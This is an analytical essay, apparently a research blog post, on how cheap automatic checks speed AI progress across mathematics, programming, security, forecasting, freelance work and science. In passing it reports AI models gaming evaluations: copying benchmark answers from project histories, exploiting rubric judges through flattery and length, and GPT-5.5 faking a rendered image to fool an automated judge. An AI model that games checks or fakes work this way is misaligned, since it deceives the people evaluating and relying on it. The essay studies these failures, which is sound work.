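| Short feedback time | Does the result arrive in seconds or minutes? | Moderate | Slow checks held back training in software and theorem proving |
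| All-or-nothing scoring | Does a long task earn nothing unless every part is right? | Strong for sudden-looking scores | Rescoring the same outputs removed many of the jumps |
| Untapped effort | Have AI companies done little training in the subject so far? | Weak | It would explain GeoBench and WeirdML, but nobody has tested that explanation |

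## Where else have automatic checks brought fast gains?

Programming resembles mathematics on nearly every row of the checklist. A computer can run a program and compare its output with the correct one, an enormous amount of code is available online, and a model can do most of the work on a computer and then start again. AI companies have also trained models heavily on programming. As these similarities would suggest, programming scores jumped too, although several of the tests behind them proved faulty.

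### Contests and repairs

Contest problems have the most reliable checks in programming, because the organisers write hidden tests for each problem in advance. In 2024 OpenAI's o1 system passed the gold threshold at the informatics olympiad for school students, but only under relaxed rules. A year later, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC, the top contest for universities, while the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

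Most professional programming is less tidy. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, uses bugs that people reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these problems, chosen after engineers screened out unfair ones.

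Scores on SWE-bench rose by 67.3 percentage points in one year, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). The rise then slowed, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) puts the best score at 74.9% in the summer of 2025 and 80.9% six months later.

Much of that slowdown came from flaws in the test. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that failed all of them could score no more than 84%. In one case, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

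Contamination, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly. Its reasoning on one of them included a parameter from the software's later release notes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of a problem and its official fix when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro.

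That recommendation lasted less than five months. The best score on the 731 public problems of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken. Engineers flagged 249 of the 731 (34.1%). The most common fault, found in 9.4% of all problems, was that the tests were too lax and would pass an incomplete repair. The other faults mostly lower a model's score, and a model that failed every problem with one of them would score about 75% at best.

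The record is above that. Some models may have guessed what the hidden tests required, but others may have copied the answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. This is an example of the proxy gap, because those models passed the tests without working out the solutions themselves.

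Measures that don't depend on one set of problems show a steadier rise. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates the longest task that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Margondai and colleagues report that this length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. A 50% success rate is a low standard, though, and in METR's data the longest tasks that models complete 80% of the time are only about a quarter as long.

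Users nonetheless noticed a sudden change. In Epoch AI's May 2026 podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham describes a "big ability spike" when coding agents, which write, run and correct code independently, started to work. Epoch AI's general index doesn't show a matching spike. Epoch AI calculates that the index has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Both observations can be right, because a steady gain in reliability can make long tasks feasible quite suddenly, as in the 50-step example.

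### Copying programs that already work

A bug report can leave out something that the tests require, but when the job is to reproduce an existing program, running the old program settles any question about what the new one should do.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, relies on automatic checks. The model gets a program's documentation and can run the program any number of times, but it can't see the code. It has to write a replacement that gives exactly the same output. About a third of the test cases stay hidden, so a model can't succeed by storing known answers, and Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if every case matches.

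Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from April 2026, rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI guesses that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 test cases, which counts as a failure under the strict rule that every test must pass. At the benchmark's launch, the same model had the highest score, 56%, and every model failed the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

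The models had probably seen the original programs in training, but memory can't be the main explanation, because they rebuilt some programs they showed no memory of and failed on others they partly remembered. There is no earlier trend to compare with, but Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, had meant the benchmark to be very hard and found that the models could already do many of his early tasks.

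Companies did the same with their own software in 2026, using the existing tests as the check. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude, with one engineer supervising, took 11 days to rewrite about 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, in the programming language Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in three and a half months, with an AI bill of about $120,000.

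People publish the rewrites that work. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) is less selective because it tests the same skill on a fixed set of programs. In late October the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 69.83%, at about $76 per test. An exact check also doesn't guarantee that a model will succeed. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns code into machine instructions, on a budget of up to $20,000. Adamczewski's impression is that Carlini stopped because attempts to make the compiled programs faster had started to add bugs.

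### Searching for better designs

Wei's example of a task with all five of his properties was fitting eleven hexagons of side 1 into the smallest possible larger one. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system attacks problems like this:

1. People write a scoring program. It takes the positions and angles of the eleven hexagons, rejects any arrangement in which two overlap, and returns the side of the smallest hexagon that contains them all.
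2. They also supply a simple program that produces some valid arrangement, however wasteful.
3. A Gemini model reads a few of the best programs so far, with their scores, and proposes changes to the code.
4. The system runs each changed program and scores the result.
5. It stores the good ones, along with some that are merely different, and returns to step 3.

AlphaEvolve packed 11 regular hexagons of side 1 into a larger regular hexagon of side 3.931, improving on the previous best of 3.943. Anybody can confirm the new figure by measuring the arrangement, but that doesn't show whether a smaller outer hexagon is possible. Area grows with the square of the side, so the outer side must be at least √11, or about 3.32, which in theory leaves plenty of room for improvement.

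Across more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about three-quarters of the time and beat it about a fifth of the time. In Google's data centres, it found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. These results are valuable, but they continue a long line of small improvements. People had already searched hard for solutions to these problems, which left little room for large gains even with a perfect automatic check.

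Wei points out that a model can usefully adapt itself to a single problem when that problem is unsolved and valuable, because solving it is the whole aim. A model that has merely adapted itself to a benchmark is a disappointment, because a benchmark is meant to predict how the model will do on other problems.

### Theoretical computer science

A hexagon arrangement can be checked by measuring it, but a claim that an algorithm is fast on every input covers infinitely many cases, so it needs a proof. Until recently, specialists took months to check such a proof.

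Linear programming is the standard method for finding the best plan under limits, such as the most profitable mix of bread and cakes from a given amount of flour and oven time. The known efficient algorithms could need more arithmetic steps when a problem's numbers had more digits. A strongly polynomial algorithm is an efficient one without that dependence, and nobody had found one in decades of trying. OpenAI released one on 24 November 2026, as the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts wrote in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026).

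The same release contained a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The constraints in a linear program define a many-dimensional shape with flat sides, and the conjecture was that a short path along the edges always joins any two corners. One shape with long paths wouldn't refute it, because the conjecture concerns how fast the paths can lengthen as shapes get more complicated. The disproof therefore needed a general argument, which passed Lean's checks.

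Earlier that month the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can gain on most random inputs. Its system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). That proof has a Lean certificate too, and specialists have since read and understood it.

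By contrast, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song did the checking themselves when they published an algorithm for connecting a network at the lowest cost. They credited an OpenAI model with the main ideas and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. Lean removes most of the work of verifying, provided somebody has confirmed that the formal statement is the right one, but it doesn't simplify or clarify the proof.

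No benchmark tracks these problems, so their recent solutions can't be compared with a trend. Still, several were solved within one month after being open for so long, which is hard to call normal progress. The checklist helps explain this, because theoretical computer science is mathematics with the same checker, and the models had already learned to write long proofs.

### Finding flaws in software

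Computer security involves both finding weaknesses in programs and showing that an attacker could use a known weakness. When a test asks for the second skill, a computer can usually confirm success. A suspected weakness is harder to judge, because it may turn out to be harmless and somebody has to spend time finding out.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them testing the second skill, into one index. On that index, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos Preview's lead was a real break in the trend, but about half the size of the jump Epoch AI estimated for the first reasoning models.

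*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, reports that the British government thinks AI's security skills now double every four months, down from its earlier estimate of eight. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built on known security flaws. It scored 39.0% on flaws from the previous three months, which were much less likely to have been in its training data. Its July predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The newer flaws may also be harder, so training exposure may not explain the whole gap between 100% and 39%, but the gain on those flaws is large either way.

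Epoch AI (2026) counted the serious flaws that 21 large software organisations disclosed each month. The record before Mythos was about 490, but the count reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Such counts depend on how hard people look, and over the same months Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use of its models to organisations that searched their own code.

Older models could already do much of this. Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* quotes a statement from AISLE, a security start-up, which says its system found 13 of the 14 flaws registered in 2025 for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes a researcher with early access to Mythos, who said AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with" for months or years.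 In curl, heavily examined networking software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Epoch AI concludes that the practical gain in finding flaws is unclear, and that Mythos's advantage is more that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. I find this case the most instructive for the checklist.

A model that can demonstrate a weakness it has found no longer needs a person to confirm that the weakness is real.

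Although more security flaws are being disclosed, the number that attackers have used, or probably will use, has so far stayed largely flat, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). There are now too few people to sort and repair the flaws that the models report.

### Proving software correct

Formal verification means proving that a program does what its specification requires on every input. Only a proof can show that a program has no faults, because testing can only reveal faults. Lean can check such proofs, so formal verification has as good a check as pure mathematics.

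In mid-2025, writing the proofs was the hard part. *VERINA* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 189 small programming tasks in Lean. The best model got about half of the specifications right, but with one attempt at each proof, it proved fewer than one program in twenty correct. That result is now far out of date, because AI has written Lean proofs millions of lines long.

Writing the specification is harder to automate, because it can only be checked against what a person intends. For example, if a specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. That takes one more line for a sorting program, but nobody could write down everything that staff expect of a hospital's booking system.

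People often write incorrect specifications even when they try to get them right. The hidden tests in software repair benchmarks are a kind of specification, and engineers found roughly a third of those in SWE-bench Pro defective. Formal verification therefore suits programs whose purpose can be stated in a sentence, such as con-leche, a proof checker whose specification is never to accept a false proof.

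### How far do gains carry over?

The best model in mathematics on 16 September 2026 was not the best at software engineering, which suggests that skill in one checkable subject does not pass freely to others. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gave GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on an index built only from mathematics benchmarks, but 164 on the software engineering index, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167.

Astra's shortfall against Fable equals less than three months of progress at 14 points a year, and the uncertainty range for a leading model spans about six points. A longer pattern is stronger evidence. Across most generations, Claude models have done better in software engineering than their overall scores imply and worse in mathematics, though the mathematics gap was closing, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). The most likely reason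 is Anthropic's training choices.

These indices can't show whether the two subjects have advanced equally fast over the years. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every subject to rise at the same overall pace, so only one-off leads are visible. Comparing scores for two successive models is more direct, so the table uses OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, and GPT-6 Astra, from September. Log-odds allow for the different starting points.

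| Test | Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | security | 5.5% | 39.0% | 2.4 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | command-line tasks | 37.3% | 57.9% | 0.8 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | software engineering | 47.5% | 53.3% | 0.2 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% | 0.1 |

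The mathematics figure is based on only six extra problems, so its exact size means little. But gains vary widely even among the computing tests, from 0.1 to 2.4. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra's score rose on Terminal-Bench and fell slightly on DeepSWE.

Some of each gain is probably shared across subjects, since one base model serves them all. The rest seems to depend on what a company trains for, and can be very narrow. For example, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8% on DeepSWE, level with Astra, but 19.1% on Terminal-Bench, a third of Astra's score.

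## Are subjects without a cheap check moving too?

Most work has no test suite or proof checker. If fast progress needed an easy check, AI would improve quickly in mathematics and programming and slowly elsewhere. A rival view is that progress now spreads to almost everything a language model can attempt.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based work tasks. Most progress looked broad and continuous (a "rising tide"), with little sign of abrupt jumps on narrow sets of tasks ("crashing waves"). This supports the rival view for text-based tasks, but the study didn't cover work in laboratories, on building sites or in most areas of design. Broad, steady gains also don't rule out jumps in particular subjects.

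### Training without an answer key

Where no program can check the answer, developers base the reward on written scoring guides, stronger models' judgments, or real outcomes that arrive later.

A scoring guide, or rubric, lists yes-or-no criteria for a good answer and gives each one a weight. Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever. The guide might give 5 points for saying that a baby under three months needs urgent care, 3 for stating what temperature counts as a fever and 2 for warning against aspirin. A language model checks the answer against each criterion. An answer that leaves out only the temperature gets a score of 0.7, which the training algorithm uses as it would use a right-or-wrong result.

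The weak point is the model that marks the answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, once with a weaker judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly credited the model with meeting and measured the share that three leading models all judged unmet. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common marking error, about a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

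The marking guide can also be at fault. Even when a model had been trained with the stronger judge, leading models preferred its answers to the untrained model's only if they marked with the guide. Without the guide, they preferred the untrained model's answers. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A list of things to include doesn't discourage errors that aren't on the list.

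*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names other exploits that are more familiar from human life: flattery, self-praise and sheer length. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) looks for gaming by having a second, stronger judge mark the same answers every 20 training steps. A judge that is always equally generous raises its scores by a constant amount, so a widening gap between the two judges' scores is a sign that the model has learned to please the first. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tries to prevent gaming by using fixed programs for the criteria that a program can check, and by showing the judge only the evidence it needs.

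A good enough judge may need no guide at all. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, tested this with a method called RLLM:

1. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, the pupil, wrote 16 answers to each of many hard mathematics problems, and a much larger model labelled them right or wrong.
2. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the judge, trained on 18,774 of these examples until it could predict the labels better.
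3. The pupil then trained on 3,000 problems whose answers were too complicated for a simple program to compare. The judge supplied the reward without seeing any correct answers.

The table gives the pupil's average score on five mathematics contests after training with different rewards.

| Source of the reward | Training problems | Answer key? | Contest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | – | – | 35.2% |
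| matching program | hard to check | yes | 35.7% |
| matching program | easy to check | yes | 39.6% |
| judge the same size as the pupil | hard to check | no | 38.8% |
| large judge, no special training | hard to check | no | 41.9% |
| large judge, trained on the pupil's answers | hard to check | no | 43.4% |

Training with a trained judge that had no answer key thus worked better than training with an exact check against the key. The result may not carry over easily to other subjects, because models learned to judge mathematics from problems with checkable answers. The judge also had to be stronger than the model being trained. When a judge of the same size was trained on that model's answers, the model did slightly worse than it did with the untrained judge. A company training its best model has no stronger model to use as the judge.

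Small errors in judging can also undermine training. In another experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems whose answers were matrices, sets or equations. On a set of disputed cases, one verifier agreed with human labels 83% of the time and another 95%. Training with the more accurate verifier raised the model's average over several benchmarks from 13.3% to 31.8%, while training with the other lowered it to 9.5%.

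Flattery can't change a real outcome, but outcomes are slow to arrive, and a single one may depend heavily on luck. Training on past events is faster, though the model may already have read what happened. Where outcomes come from expensive experiments, *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a compromise. One model proposes ways to train language models better, a second predicts how much each would help, and the first is rewarded according to that prediction. Occasional real training runs correct the predictor. Between corrections, the first model could still learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

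### Forecasting

Questions about the news have an objective check, since the event either happens or it doesn't, but the result takes weeks or months. The forecasting platform Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' lead in points per question:

| Season | Professionals' lead |
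|---|---|
| third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| first quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The score compares the logarithms of the probabilities that each side gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points means that the professionals gave the real outcome a probability of about 61% when the bots gave it 50%. A lead of 0.26 points is practically nothing, and the summer result was a statistical tie. The professionals' lead had been growing until mid-2025. The series skips the second half of that year, so we can't tell whether the bots improved in a sudden jump or a steep climb.

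Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Which bots are on the team also matters, since a team of all 274 lost by 12 points.

Bots have also done well in open forecasting contests. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) abandons his view from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In August, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, and they finished in the top two, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes him, but people whose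 systems lost money are less likely to talk about it at conferences.

Alexander explains that an AI forecaster is usually a leading general model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. If so, most of its skill comes from the general model and not from practice on forecasting questions, so its performance is good evidence that ability in one subject carries over to others. The obstacle is that few fresh questions resolve in any one month. Tournaments also favour questions that resolve quickly, so matching professionals over a summer shows little about forecasting events ten years away.

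### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, from product design and architecture to video, audio and data analysis. Each project has a client's brief and a finished version made by a paid professional. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's version is at least as good, which takes far longer than running an automated test.

Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025, and that Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8% by mid-2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November. In log-odds, the scores rose fairly steadily from −3.7 to −1.7 to −0.4, by about 0.25 or slightly more per month.

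Some of the rise in scores comes from a better test setup. In the mid-2026 tests, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent acted as a demanding client, and the first revised its work until the second was satisfied or the budget ran out.

The index also shows how hard it would be to train on such work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens both versions and compares them, and adjusted its strictness until it matched human verdicts on older models. On newer models it was far too generous:

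| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows what a judge can miss. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. Anyone who opened the 3D file would see that the picture was faked, but using professional software is one of the things AI agents do worst. A company that trained on this judge's verdicts would reward fakes. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it can be useful for comparing them.

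The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% without an easy check doesn't contradict Wei's verifier's law, which holds only that easy checking makes training easy. A task may improve for other reasons. But the rise is evidence against using the law to predict that hard-to-check work will lag far behind.

Transfer from programming probably explains much of it. The agents worked inside Claude Code and Codex CLI, which are tools made for programmers, and could also click and type in ordinary software. Much design software accepts code, so an agent can build a 3D object by writing a program. The tasks that stayed out of reach in mid-2026, such as transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game, depend on hearing or quick reactions. Skill in mathematics doesn't seem to be the source, since GPT-6 Astra, which held the mathematics record in September, scored about 21%, half as much as Fable 5.2.

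The transfer explanation fits less well with how success rates vary with task length. Models fail more often at programming tasks that take people longer, but on the index their success rate stays flat or rises slightly with the time a professional needed. Companies may also have trained models directly on design and office work, using models to judge the results. If transfer is the main cause, projects that an agent can complete by writing code should have improved the most, so a breakdown of recent scores by project type would help to separate these explanations.

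The index measures well-specified projects, which are only part of a job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) makes the same point about it and two similar tests, and concludes that high scores would not mean AI could do a digital profession from end to end. Epoch AI instead tested models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November 2026, Hong tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

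### Medicine and laboratory science

Diagnosis is easier to check than it looks, because old cases have a confirmed answer. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in which an AI system called MAI-DxO and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases after asking questions and ordering tests as they chose. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

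The scores are strong evidence of skill at reasoning from a case file, but they don't show whether patients get better as a result. A simulated patient answers from a written file, while real patients forget, misdescribe and hide symptoms, and a doctor also learns by looking at them and touching them. Journals choose puzzling cases, but many people who see a doctor have nothing serious, and needless tests can harm them. Hospitals would also send the hardest cases to specialists, whom the study did not test. Each trial to find out whether patients get better will take months or years.

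Drug development is slower still. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) announced the start of the final stage of trials for rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, and improving the model that found the drug will not make patients' lungs respond sooner.

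AI could save time by predicting which experiments will work. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026. GPT-5.4 picked the method behind a result from several options 79.2% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It correctly predicted whether a given advance would happen by a certain date 49.1% of the time, no better than guessing. It also dated advances nine and a half months too late on average.

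In one case, the model had to predict whether a study would show by a set deadline that an unusual type of opioid strengthens pain relief in mice without worsening side effects. It answered no and was wrong, though it reasoned sensibly that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear in time. When asked for a date, it gave November 2029, but the result came out in December 2025.

The yes-or-no result is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on results published before the end of its training data, so the questions can't measure foresight alone. Some describe altered versions of real findings, and telling a true version from a false one may take exact knowledge of the experiment. The models tested are also no longer the best available. Still, the study is consistent with the rest of the evidence that proposing plausible experiments is much easier than predicting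 their results.

### Law, writing and robotics

A program can easily check some legal work, such as whether a cited case exists and contains the quoted words. But a court may take years to decide whether an argument is good, and most contracts never reach a court. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests using the judgments that professions already make, for example by testing whether an AI system can publish a law review article or win a short-story contest. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for instance, the official judges marked the AI proofs. Legal drafting is mostly text, so the steady gains that Mertens and colleagues found probably extend to it, though more to routine documents than to difficult arguments.

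Reasoning training brought almost no gain on the fiction benchmark that Epoch AI examined in 2025. Training with a model judge has done better, at least when other models grade the results. In the RLLM experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that rewarded its own answers raised its win rate on creative-writing prompts from 6.9% to 14.7%. But GPT-4.1 chose the winners, and it may favor the same kinds of writing as the judge. Training with a more conventional reward model, based on human preferences, produced a win rate of 15.8%. Writing is hard to reward because readers disagree, and the preferences they share, such as for fluent and flattering prose, are easy to exploit.

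In robotics, by contrast, results are often easy to check, but practice is slow and laborious. A camera can often show within seconds whether a robot has folded a towel, but robots move at ordinary speed, break things, and need somebody to put the towel back. Developers can simulate the task much faster, but simulations copy friction and soft materials imperfectly. Anthropic reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" with Fable 5.2, which is encouraging but is little evidence of how a robot would manage in an unfamiliar kitchen.

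### Doubts about the rest of science

In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026), the astrophysicist Adam Frank doubts that the other sciences will follow mathematics. He argues that mathematics, like chess, works entirely within formal rules, so it was always going to suit machines that apply rules step by step. Progress in the other sciences starts with experiments, and AI can help design these but can't anticipate what new ones will find. Most of what science studies, such as planets, living things and societies, can't be derived from axioms. Scientists have to encounter these things in the world before they know what needs explaining, and Frank thinks today's AI is very bad at that sort of understanding.

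His strongest point is about experiments, and the slow trials and poor predictions above support it. The comparison with chess explains less. Mathematics had formal rules long before 2022, but AI did badly at it until language models had read enough mathematics and practised on checkable problems. Formal rules help mainly by making answers easy to check, and other subjects can have other ways to check answers.

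Forecasting is the best evidence against his doubts about context. Questions about elections and wars can't be answered from axioms either, and they require a sense of how institutions and people behave. Yet bots have nearly caught up with professional forecasters. Parts of natural science are close to mathematics, and Anthropic reports that its newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Such advances could come quickly in theoretical physics while experimental physicists still wait for their instruments.

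### Sorting the subjects

Here "likely soon" means AI could match typical professionals on a subject's main tests within about two years. The groups are a judgment based on the evidence above.

| Subject | Possible check | Time to a result | Main obstacle | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting near-term events | the outcome | weeks to months | few fresh questions | likely soon |
| Self-contained digital projects | comparison with a professional's work | hours | model judges accept fakes | likely soon |
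| Diagnosis from a case file | confirmed diagnosis | seconds, on old cases | files differ from patients | likely soon |
| Law | citations now, rulings later | seconds to years | no quick measure of a good argument | possible if somebody builds a check |
| Writing | readers' judgments | days to months | readers disagree, and models learn to flatter | possible if somebody builds a check |
| Open-ended office work | the employer's standards | hours to weeks | much of the standard is unwritten | possible if somebody builds a check |
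| Laboratory biology and drugs | experiments and trials | months to years | cells and patients respond at their own pace | held back by the physical world |
| Robotics | whether the robot did the task | seconds to minutes | practice is slow and costly | held back by the physical world |

The "likely soon" subjects already have high or fast-rising scores, and each has many past cases with known results. Digital projects are the least certain of the three, because a score of 41.3% still means failing most projects and nobody has demonstrated an automated judge that models can't fool.

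Training a model in law, writing or office work requires a check that stays accurate while the model makes millions of attempts to pass it. That is much harder to build than a check for a benchmark, which people only need to trust for a few hundred test cases. Without a check suitable for training, AI will probably improve in these subjects as models become more capable in general, at the steady pace seen in workers' evaluations.

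Robotics could leave the physical group sooner than drug development. Better simulators would let robots practise as quickly as programs do, and engineers can test a simulator against a real robot in an afternoon. A simulator of the human body good enough to replace a drug trial would need years of trials to show that its predictions were right.

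## How well did forecasters foresee the jumps?

Any claim about which subjects AI will master soon is a forecast, and people have made similar forecasts about AI scores since 2021. Those forecasts mostly missed the jumps in mathematics scores but were fairly accurate in the years between them.

### The 2021 contest

In August 2021, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. That month Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley computer scientist whose group had built the benchmark, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. About 60 to 70 people predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, giving ranges as well as single figures. The table shows the combined forecasts for the first year.

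| Benchmark | Skill | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | recognising small pictures altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU were above the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. The result on resisting deliberate tricks in image recognition was below the forecast, so the forecasters were not simply too pessimistic about AI. Steinhardt found this pattern worrying because that resistance matters for safety, and it was improving more slowly than expected while abilities were improving faster.

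The forecasters had expected scores on MATH of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Google's Minerva nearly reached the 2025 figure three years early, with a result published on the day the 2022 question closed. If Google had published a day later, the best published score at closing would have been 6.9%, and the 2022 forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The 2023 forecast would have been too low either way.

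Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, who gave only about a one-in-four chance that any system would score above 50.3% by 2026. Low stakes therefore don't explain the miss, even though the Hypermind prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range people could enter, but Samotsvety faced no such limit.

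Specialists did no better. Steinhardt was surprised that the crowd expected more than 50% by 2025. He asked his doctoral student Alexander Wei for a forecast for July 2025, and Wei said 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic. In July 2025, Wei announced OpenAI's gold-medal result and recalled his forecast in the announcement, which *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) reprints.

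The next round went better. A few weeks after Minerva appeared, Steinhardt published his own forecast for June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, landed at the 41st percentile of his range, which means he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better than he did. (OpenAI's step-by-step verifier had reached 78% by then, but the contest's rules excluded it because of the data it had trained on.)

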